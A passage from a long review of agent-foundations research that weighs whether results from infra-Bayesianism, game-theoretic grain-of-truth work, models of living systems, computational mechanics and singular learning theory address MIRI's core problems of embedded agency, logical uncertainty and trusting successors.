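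Others have long suspected that MIRI chose the wrong problems. In 2017, a grant-maker whose foundation had funded MIRI spent more than 100 hours with his colleagues trying to write down the case for its work on idealised reasoning. He agreed that existing theories of ideal agents were unsatisfying, but he found no example of a complete set of axioms for reasoning, such as AIXI, helping anyone design or fix a real AI system. He gave such work about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI, and about a 10% chance of being very helpful once he allowed for other approaches, such as training AIs to reason the way people do. The foundation had also asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and their reviews generally gave it the impression that the research would do little to reduce the risk. He didn't think the reviewers had simply misunderstood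 the papers, because they described them accurately. But he believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up, so he did not treat a lack of outside interest as decisive.

Later work partly supports both sides. Demski now thinks that proving every action safe was a poor way to set up the problem of trust, which is roughly what a sceptic would have predicted in 2013. But he came to this view by working on tiling, and he is still asking when one agent can trust another. Logical induction solved its problem about as well as its designers hoped, and they thought that fast, approximate versions might eventually learn logical patterns in practice. If that never happens, the sceptics will have been right about its usefulness but wrong about whether people can make progress on such questions.

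The 2025 tiling theorem offers some support for the view that the shortage is of people. Demski had asked for collaborators for about ten hours a week over three and a half months, and a theorem with two new co-authors appeared the same year. But he had also warned that extra mathematicians could make only limited progress. He had separated out some parts that people could treat as ordinary mathematics, but he thought that new tiling theorems need new ideas, and that coming up with those takes philosophical skill.

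## Theorems from learning theory and from models of living systems

The relevance claim is that work imported from other traditions doesn't help with the core problems. The best way to check this is to ask which assumption a particular theorem removes, and whether that assumption was blocking progress on the core problems. Learning theory and the study of living systems have both produced theorems that remove such assumptions, mostly on world-models and decision theory. They help much less with how an agent could trust a smarter successor.

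### Worlds too large to model

Kosoy said in a podcast interview, AXRP (2021), that a Bayesian agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". The agent has to compute what each of its hypotheses predicts, so running any one hypothesis must take less computation than running the whole agent. An exact model of a world that contains the agent would take at least as much computation as the agent, so it can't be one of the agent's hypotheses.

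Kosoy and Appel responded with infra-Bayesianism, which they introduced under their forum names, Vanessa and Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They noted there that theorists had good results on prediction without realizability but few on agents that act. Their agent tries to learn properties of the world, such as "every other bit in this stream is 0", rather than a complete description of it. It can learn this property even if it can never predict the remaining bits. A hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that have the property. The set is convex, meaning any weighted average of two members is also a member. The agent picks the option whose lowest expected payoff across the set is highest.

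Suppose an agent knows only that a bent coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays $1 on heads is worth at least 30 cents, and one that pays $1 on tails is worth at least 40 cents. Half a bet on each pays 50 cents whatever happens, so the infra-Bayesian agent chooses that. An ordinary Bayesian has to settle on one probability. If it uses 0.45, it bets on tails and expects 55 cents, but it averages only 40 cents if the true probability is 0.6.

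Appel and Kosoy use a game to show why learning from evidence is harder with sets. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". One of two payoff rules applies, and the agent has no probability for either.

| Rule | Coin heads, says "heads" | Coin heads, says "tails" | Coin tails, says "heads" | Coin tails, says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse heads | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

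The agent should say "tails" when the coin lands tails. If it always says "tails", its expected value is 0.5 under the copy rule and 0.75 under the other, so its worst case is 0.5. If it matches the coin, its expected value is 1 under the copy rule but 0.25 under the other, so its worst case is 0.25. Always saying "tails" is therefore the better plan.

If the coin lands heads and the agent forgets about the tails case, each word earns 1 under one rule and 0 under the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. In Appel and Kosoy's solution, the agent remembers how much each rule contributed in the tails case, which is 0.5 for the copy rule and 0.25 for the other. With these amounts added, saying "heads" is worth 1 under the copy rule and 0.25 under the other, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, so the agent says "tails" as it had planned. Its later choices agree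 with its earlier ones, and it has no reason to commit itself in advance. Reflective stability requires something similar, though here the later self is no smarter than the earlier one.

One reader of the sequence objected to worst-case reasoning on two grounds. People don't choose their plans according to what would happen if they had a stroke in the next few seconds, and an agent whose hypotheses leave something out doesn't know the real worst case either. The reply was that worst-case reasoning makes guarantees possible. If an agent can learn a class of hypotheses, and the true environment satisfies one of them, a sufficiently patient agent will do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. Optimistic reasoning offers no comparable guarantee. The reply answers the second point less well than the first, because the agent still needs at least one true hypothesis. That hypothesis can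 be incomplete, though, and one like "every other bit is 0" is much easier to get right than a complete model of the world.

### Newcomb's problem without a theory of counterfactuals

Worst-case choice also provides a way to handle problems in which others predict the agent. Appel and Kosoy imagine an adversary, Murphy, who looks at the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment the hypothesis allows. Newcomb's problem has two environments. In one, the predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box and has filled it. In the other, the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and has left the closed box empty. Appel and Kosoy add a rule that the agent gets an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, if it ever does something the predictor didn't expect.

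Murphy always picks the environment in which the prediction is right, because a wrong prediction would send the agent to Nirvana. An agent that takes one box therefore gets $1 million, and an agent that takes both gets $1,000. The agent compares these two amounts and takes one box. It doesn't need to work out what would follow if its program had a different output, which is the question that functional decision theory left open.

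A reader pointed out that an evidential agent that gave no weight to mistaken predictions would do the same. This is true in Newcomb's problem, but the theories differ on counterfactual mugging, where a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for a small payment. On heads, it gives the agent a large sum if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The infra-Bayesian agent pays even after seeing tails, as an updateless agent would, but an evidential agent refuses. Kosoy said in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that on Newcomb-like problems the agent's behaviour is more or less equivalent to functional decision theory.

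The basic version of the trick needs fixing. If the reward in Nirvana is infinite, the trick covers every problem in which the environment responds to the agent's policy, but the mathematics is ugly and the agent can't randomise. Limiting the reward to the ordinary maximum, received forever, is more elegant but covers fewer problems. Appel later wrote that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows naturally from well-chosen mathematics.

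Appel and Kosoy have another reason to avoid randomising, which comes directly from embedded agency. A theory that lets an agent toss a private coin assumes that the agent has a source of random bits that nothing else in the world can read or disturb. But a real agent's random number generator is a physical device that might be biased, insecure or missing, so Appel and Kosoy treat it as part of the environment.

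This is real progress on a core problem, but the hypothesis already states that the predictor responds to the agent's policy. An agent that had to work out from an unfamiliar program's code whether the program's decisions were linked to its own would need some other way to find the right hypothesis.

### Finding the agent inside physics

Basic infra-Bayesianism keeps AIXI's assumption that the universe divides cleanly into an agent and an environment, which exchange actions and observations. Physics has no such division, so predicting what a robot will see from a theory of particles requires bridge rules that translate the state of the universe into pixels on the robot's camera, and the robot's commands into movements of its arm. These rules make hypotheses longer, which can greatly slow an agent that learns by acting. For example, an agent that has to guess a password, and gets no reward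 until it succeeds, needs about twice as long for each extra bit in the password.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel try to do without this division. Each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs, and a construction called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1. Roughly speaking, the universe is running the program if, under the agent's hypothesis, a certain screen would look different in the two cases. If everything would look the same either way, the universe isn't running it. The agent can then locate itself in the universe by finding where its own source code is running, and on what inputs.

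The theory needs sets of probability distributions rather than a single one. If an agent is certain what 2 + 2 equals, it can't usefully ask whether the universe is running that sum, because the answer will always be yes. For the question to be meaningful, the agent must treat the result as unknown and assign it no probabilities. It must treat its own future actions the same way. Physicalism therefore directly addresses world-models for embedded agents and gives uncertainty about computations a central role. Its main purpose, however, is to locate agents, not to assign probabilities to unproved theorems as logical induction does.

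The drawback is a strange restriction on what an agent can want. Kosoy and Appel's agents can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room or a green room, seeing neither must be its worst outcome and seeing both its best, whatever it thinks of the colours. Agents of this kind could not regard anything as worse than the destruction of the universe, but people easily can. When a reader asked how the theory could then describe human beings, Kosoy replied that she didn't know, and offered several possibilities. In a later review she wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange, but that she still considered physicalism her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world it is part of.

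Few people can improve on that guess, and the theory is less useful to the field if hardly anyone can build on it. Several readers who wanted to understand it said they could not follow the mathematics, including one who was already interested in the problem the theory addresses.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

In the same review, Kosoy wrote that she had spent most of the past year on regret bounds for simpler problems and had made little progress on physicalism. A regret bound limits how much an agent loses while it is still learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves such bounds for agents whose hypotheses are incomplete.

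In each round, the agent chooses an action, sees an outcome and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A model assigns to each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. Nature may pick any distribution in the set, may change its choice from round to round, and may react to what the agent has done. One example is a household robot. It can give fairly exact odds for how a cup will move when pushed, but it can give only a range of odds for what the people in the house will do, and they may change their behaviour because of the robot. A model counts as true if nature always picks from its sets, so several models can be true at once.

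Each model guarantees some reward per round to an agent that knows the model and plays its best action. Regret is the total of these guaranteed rewards over all rounds minus the learning agent's expected total reward. If regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. With a constant of one, it is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on regret don't meet, but they are close enough to determine which classes of models an agent can learn with regret that grows as the number of rounds raised to some power below one.

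They also improve on earlier results in two special cases. In one, the agent plays repeated episodes in an environment with a fixed list of states. The best previous bound grew as the number of episodes to the power of two-thirds, and the new one grows as the square root of that number. To cut the average loss by a factor of ten, an agent would need 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one. Kosoy had studied the other case in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). The bound there used to grow with the square of the number of dimensions in the class of models, and it now grows in proportion to that number.

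Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one could match its regret in the case with episodes. This is a serious gap in a theory for agents that are smaller than their world. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computation is needed for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. It cites Kosoy's alignment agenda and a paper of hers from the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, a mainstream academic venue. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that, among agents that learn from rewards, infra-Bayesian ones are more robust in the worst case than classical ones.

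The bounds don't assume realizability, but they still treat the agent as separate from its environment. The agent has a fixed set of actions, and nothing that happens in the world can damage or rewrite it. Physicalism drops this separation, but the bounds don't cover it. A critic could say that Kosoy did what Wentworth's Carol does, and turned from a problem she didn't know how to approach to one where she could prove theorems. But realizability is one of the obstacles described in *Embedded Agency*, and Appel and Kosoy motivate their paper with the same argument about agents smaller than their world. It would be fairer to say that they made progress on one part of the problem but not on another.

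### Agents that model their equals

Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent manage without a completely accurate hypothesis. An older problem in game theory is whether agents could have such a hypothesis when the world includes other agents as capable as they are. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed it in 1993, having shown that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth.

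This is hard to arrange. Suppose Alice considers every strategy that a computer program could follow, and works out her best response to the whole mixture. No program can evaluate that mixture, so her own strategy is not among those she considered. If Bob reasons in the same way, his strategy isn't among them either, and Alice has given zero probability to what he actually does. Adding their strategies to the mixture changes the best responses to it. Several impossibility results followed Kalai and Lehrer's paper, and for a long time researchers knew of only small classes of strategies that worked.

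It is also impossible for a program to predict every player perfectly in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player could run the program on itself and do the opposite of what it predicted.

Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of MIRI's 2014 agenda, and her colleagues found a way around this in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with a probability above one half?", even if the program consults the oracle. When the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks this question about itself and does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a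 probability of exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed.

The oracle's answers affect what programs do, and the programs' behavior determines which answers are correct. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this loop, a set of answers that remains correct when programs act on it. At the fixed point in matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time, which is also the standard game-theoretic solution.

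*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) uses such oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Its class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable set of beliefs about the class. When the players know the game and repeat it forever, Bayesian players with beliefs over this class come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only its own strategy. A variant works for players who don't know the game. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor had published a solution with Fallenstein in 2016, but the new paper acknowledges that the earlier one did not fully correctly formulate or prove an answer to Kalai and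 Lehrer's original question.

All the results are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right strategy, but nobody can tell at any stage how close the latest guess is. This is better than a purely imaginary oracle but still far from a usable algorithm.

The result removes the assumption that an agent is smarter than everything it has to model, as AIXI would have to be. That assumption was one of the original complaints about AIXI, so the theorem bears directly on world-models. It does not address logical uncertainty, which is assumed away by giving the agents an oracle. The agents must also share the same oracle. In a Nash equilibrium, each player treats the others' strategies as fixed, and the newer decision theories reject this when the players are copies of one another.

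### The same questions at Google

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also reject this treatment, and they came to the problem from outside the alignment field. Most of them belong to Paradigms of Intelligence, a Google research team, and they began with a practical difficulty in training several AI agents together. Standard reinforcement learning improves an agent's behaviour on past data, which is a poor guide to what the other agents will do next if they are also learning. Each agent has to predict others that are predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues therefore argue that an agent should model itself as part of its world, citing Demski and Garrabrant for the idea.

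Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent inside it, so what the agent learns about itself can also be evidence about others. Two copies of one AI, for example, are likely to behave alike. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An agent that expects the other to match its move with probability *p* expects 2*p* from cooperating and 3 − 2*p* from defecting. It cooperates if *p* is above three-quarters, so it may cooperate even with an imperfect copy of itself.

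Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, settle into a new kind of equilibrium in which each does the best it can given its beliefs about the others and about its similarity to them. They build on the work of Wyeth and colleagues and use reflective oracles to get the grain of truth for a class that includes every computable universe. They also show that an agent which prefers simpler hypotheses will expect some similarity between itself and its environment from the start, because a program that describes two similar agents can reuse code and so be shorter than one that describes two different agents.

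This is good evidence of uptake outside the alignment community, with a few qualifications. Hutter co-wrote both this paper and the one on the grain of truth, so the idea may have spread through one person. Meulemans and colleagues mainly want AI agents to cooperate and negotiate well, and don't set out to make a powerful AI trustworthy. Their agents follow evidential decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares criticise for its answer to the smoking lesion. But the paper is about the subject of *Embedded Agency*, and no funder had to persuade Meulemans and colleagues to care about MIRI's agenda. Researchers who classed it as ordinary learning theory because of where it came from would have overlooked one of the more substantial recent treatments of an original problem.

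### When a physical system has beliefs

All these theories start with something already defined as an agent. Researchers who study living systems often have to start with a physical object, such as a cell, and ask whether it makes sense to say it believes or wants anything. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) propose a test for beliefs. An observer assigns a belief to each internal state of a machine. The assignment is consistent if, whenever the machine receives an input and changes state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes' theorem would give. The beliefs can be wrong about the machine's surroundings, as long as they change according to Bayes' theorem.

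*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals to this kind of interpretation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard problem in which someone must act to earn rewards without seeing the full state of the world. Biehl and Virgo say that a machine can consistently be interpreted as an agent if the beliefs assigned to it obey Bayes' theorem and its outputs are the best actions for some POMDP, given those beliefs. The machine never has to observe the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

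Their worked example is a machine whose internal state is a number *m* between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, and it updates *m* by a fixed formula after each input. An observer can read *m* as the machine's probability that a hidden variable equals 1 rather than 2. Suppose *m* is 0, which the observer reads as certainty that the variable is 2. The machine takes action 1. In the model, the variable is then equally likely to become 1 or 2. Input 1 arrives with probability 1/5 if the new value is 1 and 3/5 if it is 2. If input 1 arrives, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.25 that the variable is 1. The machine's own formula, which isn't defined in terms of beliefs, also moves *m* to 0.25.

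Biehl and Virgo assume that the boundary between the machine and the world is given in advance. They also require exact Bayesian updating, which excludes systems that only approximate it. Both are strong assumptions to make about a living thing.

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything able to regulate a system well has to be a model of it, but their proof established something weaker. Researchers in artificial life, who build simple systems with lifelike behaviour, have made many that do their jobs with no apparent model inside. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a version of the claim that covers these systems by changing what it means to have a model.

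An observer chooses a system to treat as the agent and a set of good situations, each of which pairs a state of the agent with a state of its environment. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty subset of these situations that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. When the agent is in a given internal state, its belief is the set of environment states paired with that state in the subset.

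For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. After each change, the thermostat senses only whether the room is below 22°C, and turns the heating on if it is and off otherwise. The room can stay in the good range forever, with the heating on at 19, 20 or 21 degrees and off from 22 to 25. So an observer can say that when the thermostat is heating, it believes the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. After a minute of heating, it should expect 20 to 22. If the sensor then shows that the room is below 22, only 20 and 21 remain possible, and both are within the 19 to 21 range that the observer associates with heating. That range still includes 19, which has been ruled out, but the theorem allows the thermostat to lose this information.

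Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. These beliefs are about the agent's environment, whether it regulates the temperature of a room or of its own body. They drop the requirement in their earlier result that the agent see its whole environment.

This matters for the core problems because Emmy has no clear boundary between herself and the world, and most theories of agency begin by drawing one. Virgo and colleagues treat both the boundary and the goal as choices. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames similarly allow many divisions of the same world. Neither approach determines which division is right. Virgo and colleagues suggest studying every possible division at once, scoring them against each other, or using a biological criterion that counts a state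 as good if the organism still exists in it.

### Interpretations that come too easily

A doorstop holding a door open has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute to it a single belief, which never changes and is always correct. The theorem then implies that the doorstop has a model of its environment. This looks absurd and suggests that the definition is far too broad.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, had already proved a stronger form of the difficulty. They consider only a system's outward behaviour, and show that any such behaviour is optimal for some goal in some imagined environment. If the behaviour is deterministic, there is a goal for which no other behaviour would do as well, because an observer can suppose that the system believes it will lose all hope of success if it ever acts differently. This result, which they call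 "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", means that nobody can identify agents just by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something.

This is a serious limitation for alignment. A theory that attributes goals to an AI is useful only if it can distinguish the goal that explains what the AI will do next from the endless others that fit what it has done so far. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better. They suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and computation, which they have only begun to study.

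Virgo and colleagues reply that a good theory has to include the doorstop, and that the interesting question is how trivial a system's model is. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and who succeeds because of those changes. Most living things lie somewhere between the two. The observer chooses the interpretation, but the patterns that make it possible are real features of the system. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but the hard part is then measuring triviality, and nobody has yet supplied a measure. Until someone does, the theorem is more useful for clarifying what people assume when they call something an agent than for finding agents.

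The work on outward behaviour also produced a result that tends to be hard to see in ordinary decision theory. Suppose a system wants to succeed at least once. With probability 0.9 it succeeds at the first step, without knowing it, and enters a situation where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters one where only action B brings success. The system should choose B, although it is probably in the first situation, because there it has already succeeded and its choice makes no difference. To an observer, it looks as if the system believes it is in the second situation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), by McGregor and colleagues, proves that an observer can always attribute beliefs that update in this way, as though the system had not yet succeeded. Someone inferring an AI's beliefs from its behaviour could therefore mistake a preference for a belief. As in the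 companion paper, the mathematics does not involve the system's internal workings.

None of this work helps with logical uncertainty, as an example from McGregor and colleagues shows. Someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits but not that the number of biscuits, squared, is 49. Both statements are true in exactly the same states of the world. These theories treat a belief as a set of possible states or a probability distribution over them, so they cannot distinguish the two, and logical uncertainty consists of such differences. McGregor and colleagues think that capturing them would take significant additional machinery. The limitation is even clearer in Biehl and Virgo's theory, which requires every belief to be the exact result of applying Bayes' theorem.

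### Why the names don't settle it

"Learning theory" includes infra-Bayesianism, which was designed to address a core problem, that of agents smaller than their world. It also includes much work that avoids this problem by assuming that the true environment belongs to a known, simple family. The Carnegie Mellon organisers therefore made their heading less informative when they shortened "infra-Bayesian learning theory" to "learning theory", but they did not necessarily move it away from the core problems.

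The label "biology" is no more reliable. McGregor and colleagues studied what it means for something to have beliefs and goals, with support from PIBBSS and Kulveit's research group, two of the organisations most closely associated with the wider field. The John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on large scientific and philosophical questions, paid for much of Virgo and Biehl's work, and that money was probably never available for decision theory at MIRI.

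It works better to sort results by the assumptions they remove. A result belongs near the core if it drops an assumption that an embedded agent can't meet, such as having a complete model of the world, rivals simpler than itself or a ready-made boundary. By this standard, the relevance claim is false of either tradition as a whole. A narrower version holds, because the theorems are spread very unevenly across MIRI's original problems. Most concern world-models, and several also bear on decision theory. The strongest results on mutual prediction rely on an oracle that removes logical uncertainty, and the work on living systems can't express logical uncertainty at all. None of the theorems shows how an agent could justifiably trust a successor whose reasoning it can't follow, so they offer very little to a critic who cares most about reflective stability.

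## Experiments on trained networks from computational mechanics and singular learning theory

The worry about dilution applies more to computational mechanics and singular learning theory than to infra-Bayesianism. Neither of the two began as an answer to MIRI's questions, and each now has its own research group, Simplex for computational mechanics and Timaeus for singular learning theory. Their main evidence comes from experiments on neural networks, so one can check the claim that they are relevant to MIRI's questions by looking at what each network had to do, and in particular whether it modelled itself, reasoned about unproved logical facts or chose a successor.

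### Belief states in a small transformer

Suppose an observer knows exactly how some process works but can't see which hidden state it is in. The observer's *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state, given the process's output so far. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states inside a trained network. Their main example was a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. At each step it emits the letter A, B or C and either stays in its current state or moves to another. The table gives the probabilities for A.

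| Current state | Emits A and goes to state 1 | Emits A and goes to state 2 | Emits A and goes to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

To update a belief *η*, the observer multiplies it by the observed letter's matrix *T* and divides the result by its sum, so that the probabilities again add up to one. The new belief is therefore *ηT* / (sum of *ηT*). Before any letter appears, each state has a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, multiplying by its matrix gives 0.2833, 0.025 and 0.025. These add up to one third, the probability of seeing an A, and dividing by that sum gives a new belief of 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. A second A would raise the first number to about 97%. If the second letter were B instead, the belief would become about 36%, 59% and 5%.

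Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all the beliefs an observer of Mess3 could reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Predicting that a network would produce this shape was demanding, because a network would be unlikely to produce it by chance.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next letter. It had four layers, took at most ten letters at a time, and was never given the hidden states. For each input, they recorded the 64 numbers in the network's final residual stream, the running record that every layer reads and adds to. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that came closest to the correct belief. The resulting points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

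A regression with 64 inputs might find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several controls. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, the error was about the same. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design.

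In Mess3, a belief is closely tied to the odds for the next letter, so the network might have encoded only those odds. To rule this out, Shai and colleagues used another process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's activations, while distances between next-bit odds accounted for only 31%. This pattern appeared only when they combined the activations from all the layers.

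The experiment is good evidence that a network trained to predict one symbol at a time can encode information about the more distant future. It didn't show whether the network used this information or how it did the updating. The experiment also came from the broad field, since Gietelink Oldenziel was a co-author and two other co-authors were at PIBBSS. It involved none of the core problems, because the hidden states belonged to an outside process that the network could not affect.

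### From ideal observers to limited ones

An ideal observer updates its belief one letter at a time, but a transformer processes all the earlier letters in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention heads, which combine information from earlier positions, carry out a restricted form of Bayesian updating. By adding this restriction to the equations for ideal prediction, they could predict in detail the heads' behavior and the geometry of the transformer's representations.

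This work is closer to MIRI's questions than the 2024 experiment, because an embedded agent also can't carry out the ideal calculation, and Piotrowski and colleagues worked out how one particular limit changes a reasoner's beliefs. But they still studied uncertainty about chance events rather than about the results of computations.

In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and other colleagues at Simplex then asked what happens when the world has several parts. They trained a network on data from five independent hidden processes, combined so that the network saw only one symbol at each step. A joint belief about all five processes needs 242 numbers, but five separate beliefs need only ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135.

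When the experimenters replaced some symbols at random, beliefs about the five processes became entangled, so tracking them separately lost information. The networks still began with separate beliefs, settling on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and using more only later. This has some bearing on world-models, because one would expect an agent smaller than its world to use a compact, slightly wrong model. However, larger networks with plenty of room for the full joint belief showed the same preference, so lack of space can't be the only reason for it.

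Researchers in computational mechanics also study questions of their own. For example, *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that, for certain processes, the activations of trained networks match belief states based on the mathematics of quantum theory better than they match classical approximations. This finding about prediction is interesting, but it is hard to see how it would help an agent decide whether to trust its successor.

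### Watching agents from outside

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the subject of agent foundations. It trained transformers on the joint record of two agents in a loop, where each agent's actions are the other's observations. A linear map recovered separate beliefs about the two agents with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of at least 0.992.

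Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network's predictions depended on the encoded beliefs. They replaced the belief about one agent with the one a different history would have produced, and the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. They note that the intervention did not work well for every process they tried. The 2024 experiment did not include this kind of intervention.

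Separate beliefs also require far fewer numbers than a joint belief. In one set-up, each agent passed messages to the next. With five agents, a complete joint belief needs 59,048 numbers, but separate beliefs need 40. The networks represented the beliefs separately. In another set-up, when the experimenters removed one agent's actions from the record, the networks needed an average of 27 dimensions instead of 16. An observer who can't see what one agent does has to keep track of how that agent's possible states relate to the other agent's.

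But an "agent" in this work is any device with a memory that turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities, whether or not it has goals. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that two such devices in a loop could have produced any joint sequence, so it is trivial to find a description in terms of agents. They are more interested in when that description is compact, which is a better test. More importantly for the core problems, the transformer is not one of the agents. Its predictions change nothing in the loop and it has no reason to model itself, so it is in Alexei's position rather than Emmy's.

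### How far this reaches into language models

These networks were small, and the experimenters had trained them only on the processes being studied. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used six pretrained language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters. Without further training, they gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models therefore had to infer how each process behaved as well as which state it was in.

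After enough letters, linear maps recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. R² was very low for shuffled and random beliefs. Balcells and colleagues also inserted different beliefs at the last ten positions, and the models' predictions shifted towards what those beliefs implied. These results go substantially beyond those from the toy networks, because nobody had built these models to track such processes.

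These results are limited partly because Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well. Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, typically predicted only about as accurately as a method that looks at the last three to five letters, although its activations contained more information than that. The belief also includes the odds for the next letter, so the interventions may have worked partly by changing those odds.

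*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested a case between three-letter sequences and ordinary writing. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while a program nudged it in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next and occasionally moved to a neighbour on the ring. A new 110-million-parameter model trained on this text encoded the correct belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, still reached 0.41 on the ring text. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and learning how the direction moved around the ring added only 0.08.

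Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief states in ordinary text with nothing planted in it. He searched Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, for groups of internal features whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. He found 13 candidates and tested whether each group as a whole predicted the next word better than its best single feature. Five passed. In the figures, none of the three comparison groups made from random features passed, although one caption says one did.

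One of the five groups seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person. When Levinson pushed the model towards one corner or another, the text changed as intended about 42% of the time for this group, compared with 36% for the best random group. He calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right. The case for belief states is therefore strong for artificial sequences but weak for natural language. Even in the best cases, the beliefs are about what produced the text, and the experiments don't show that a model has beliefs about itself.

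### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory mainly uses a quantity called the *local learning coefficient* to work out which of many equally good parameter settings learning will tend toward.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) defines the local learning coefficient at a point where no small change to a network's parameters would reduce its loss, the measure of its errors. Nearby parameter settings whose loss is higher by no more than a small amount ε occupy a volume that shrinks with ε, roughly in proportion to ε raised to some power λ, and the coefficient is λ.

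For example, suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*. If the loss is *a*² + *b*², the near-optimal settings form a disc with an area of πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is *a*² and *b* makes no difference, they form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is one half. Making ε a hundred times smaller divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's by only 10. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings do almost as well, and such a solution counts as simple in the theory.

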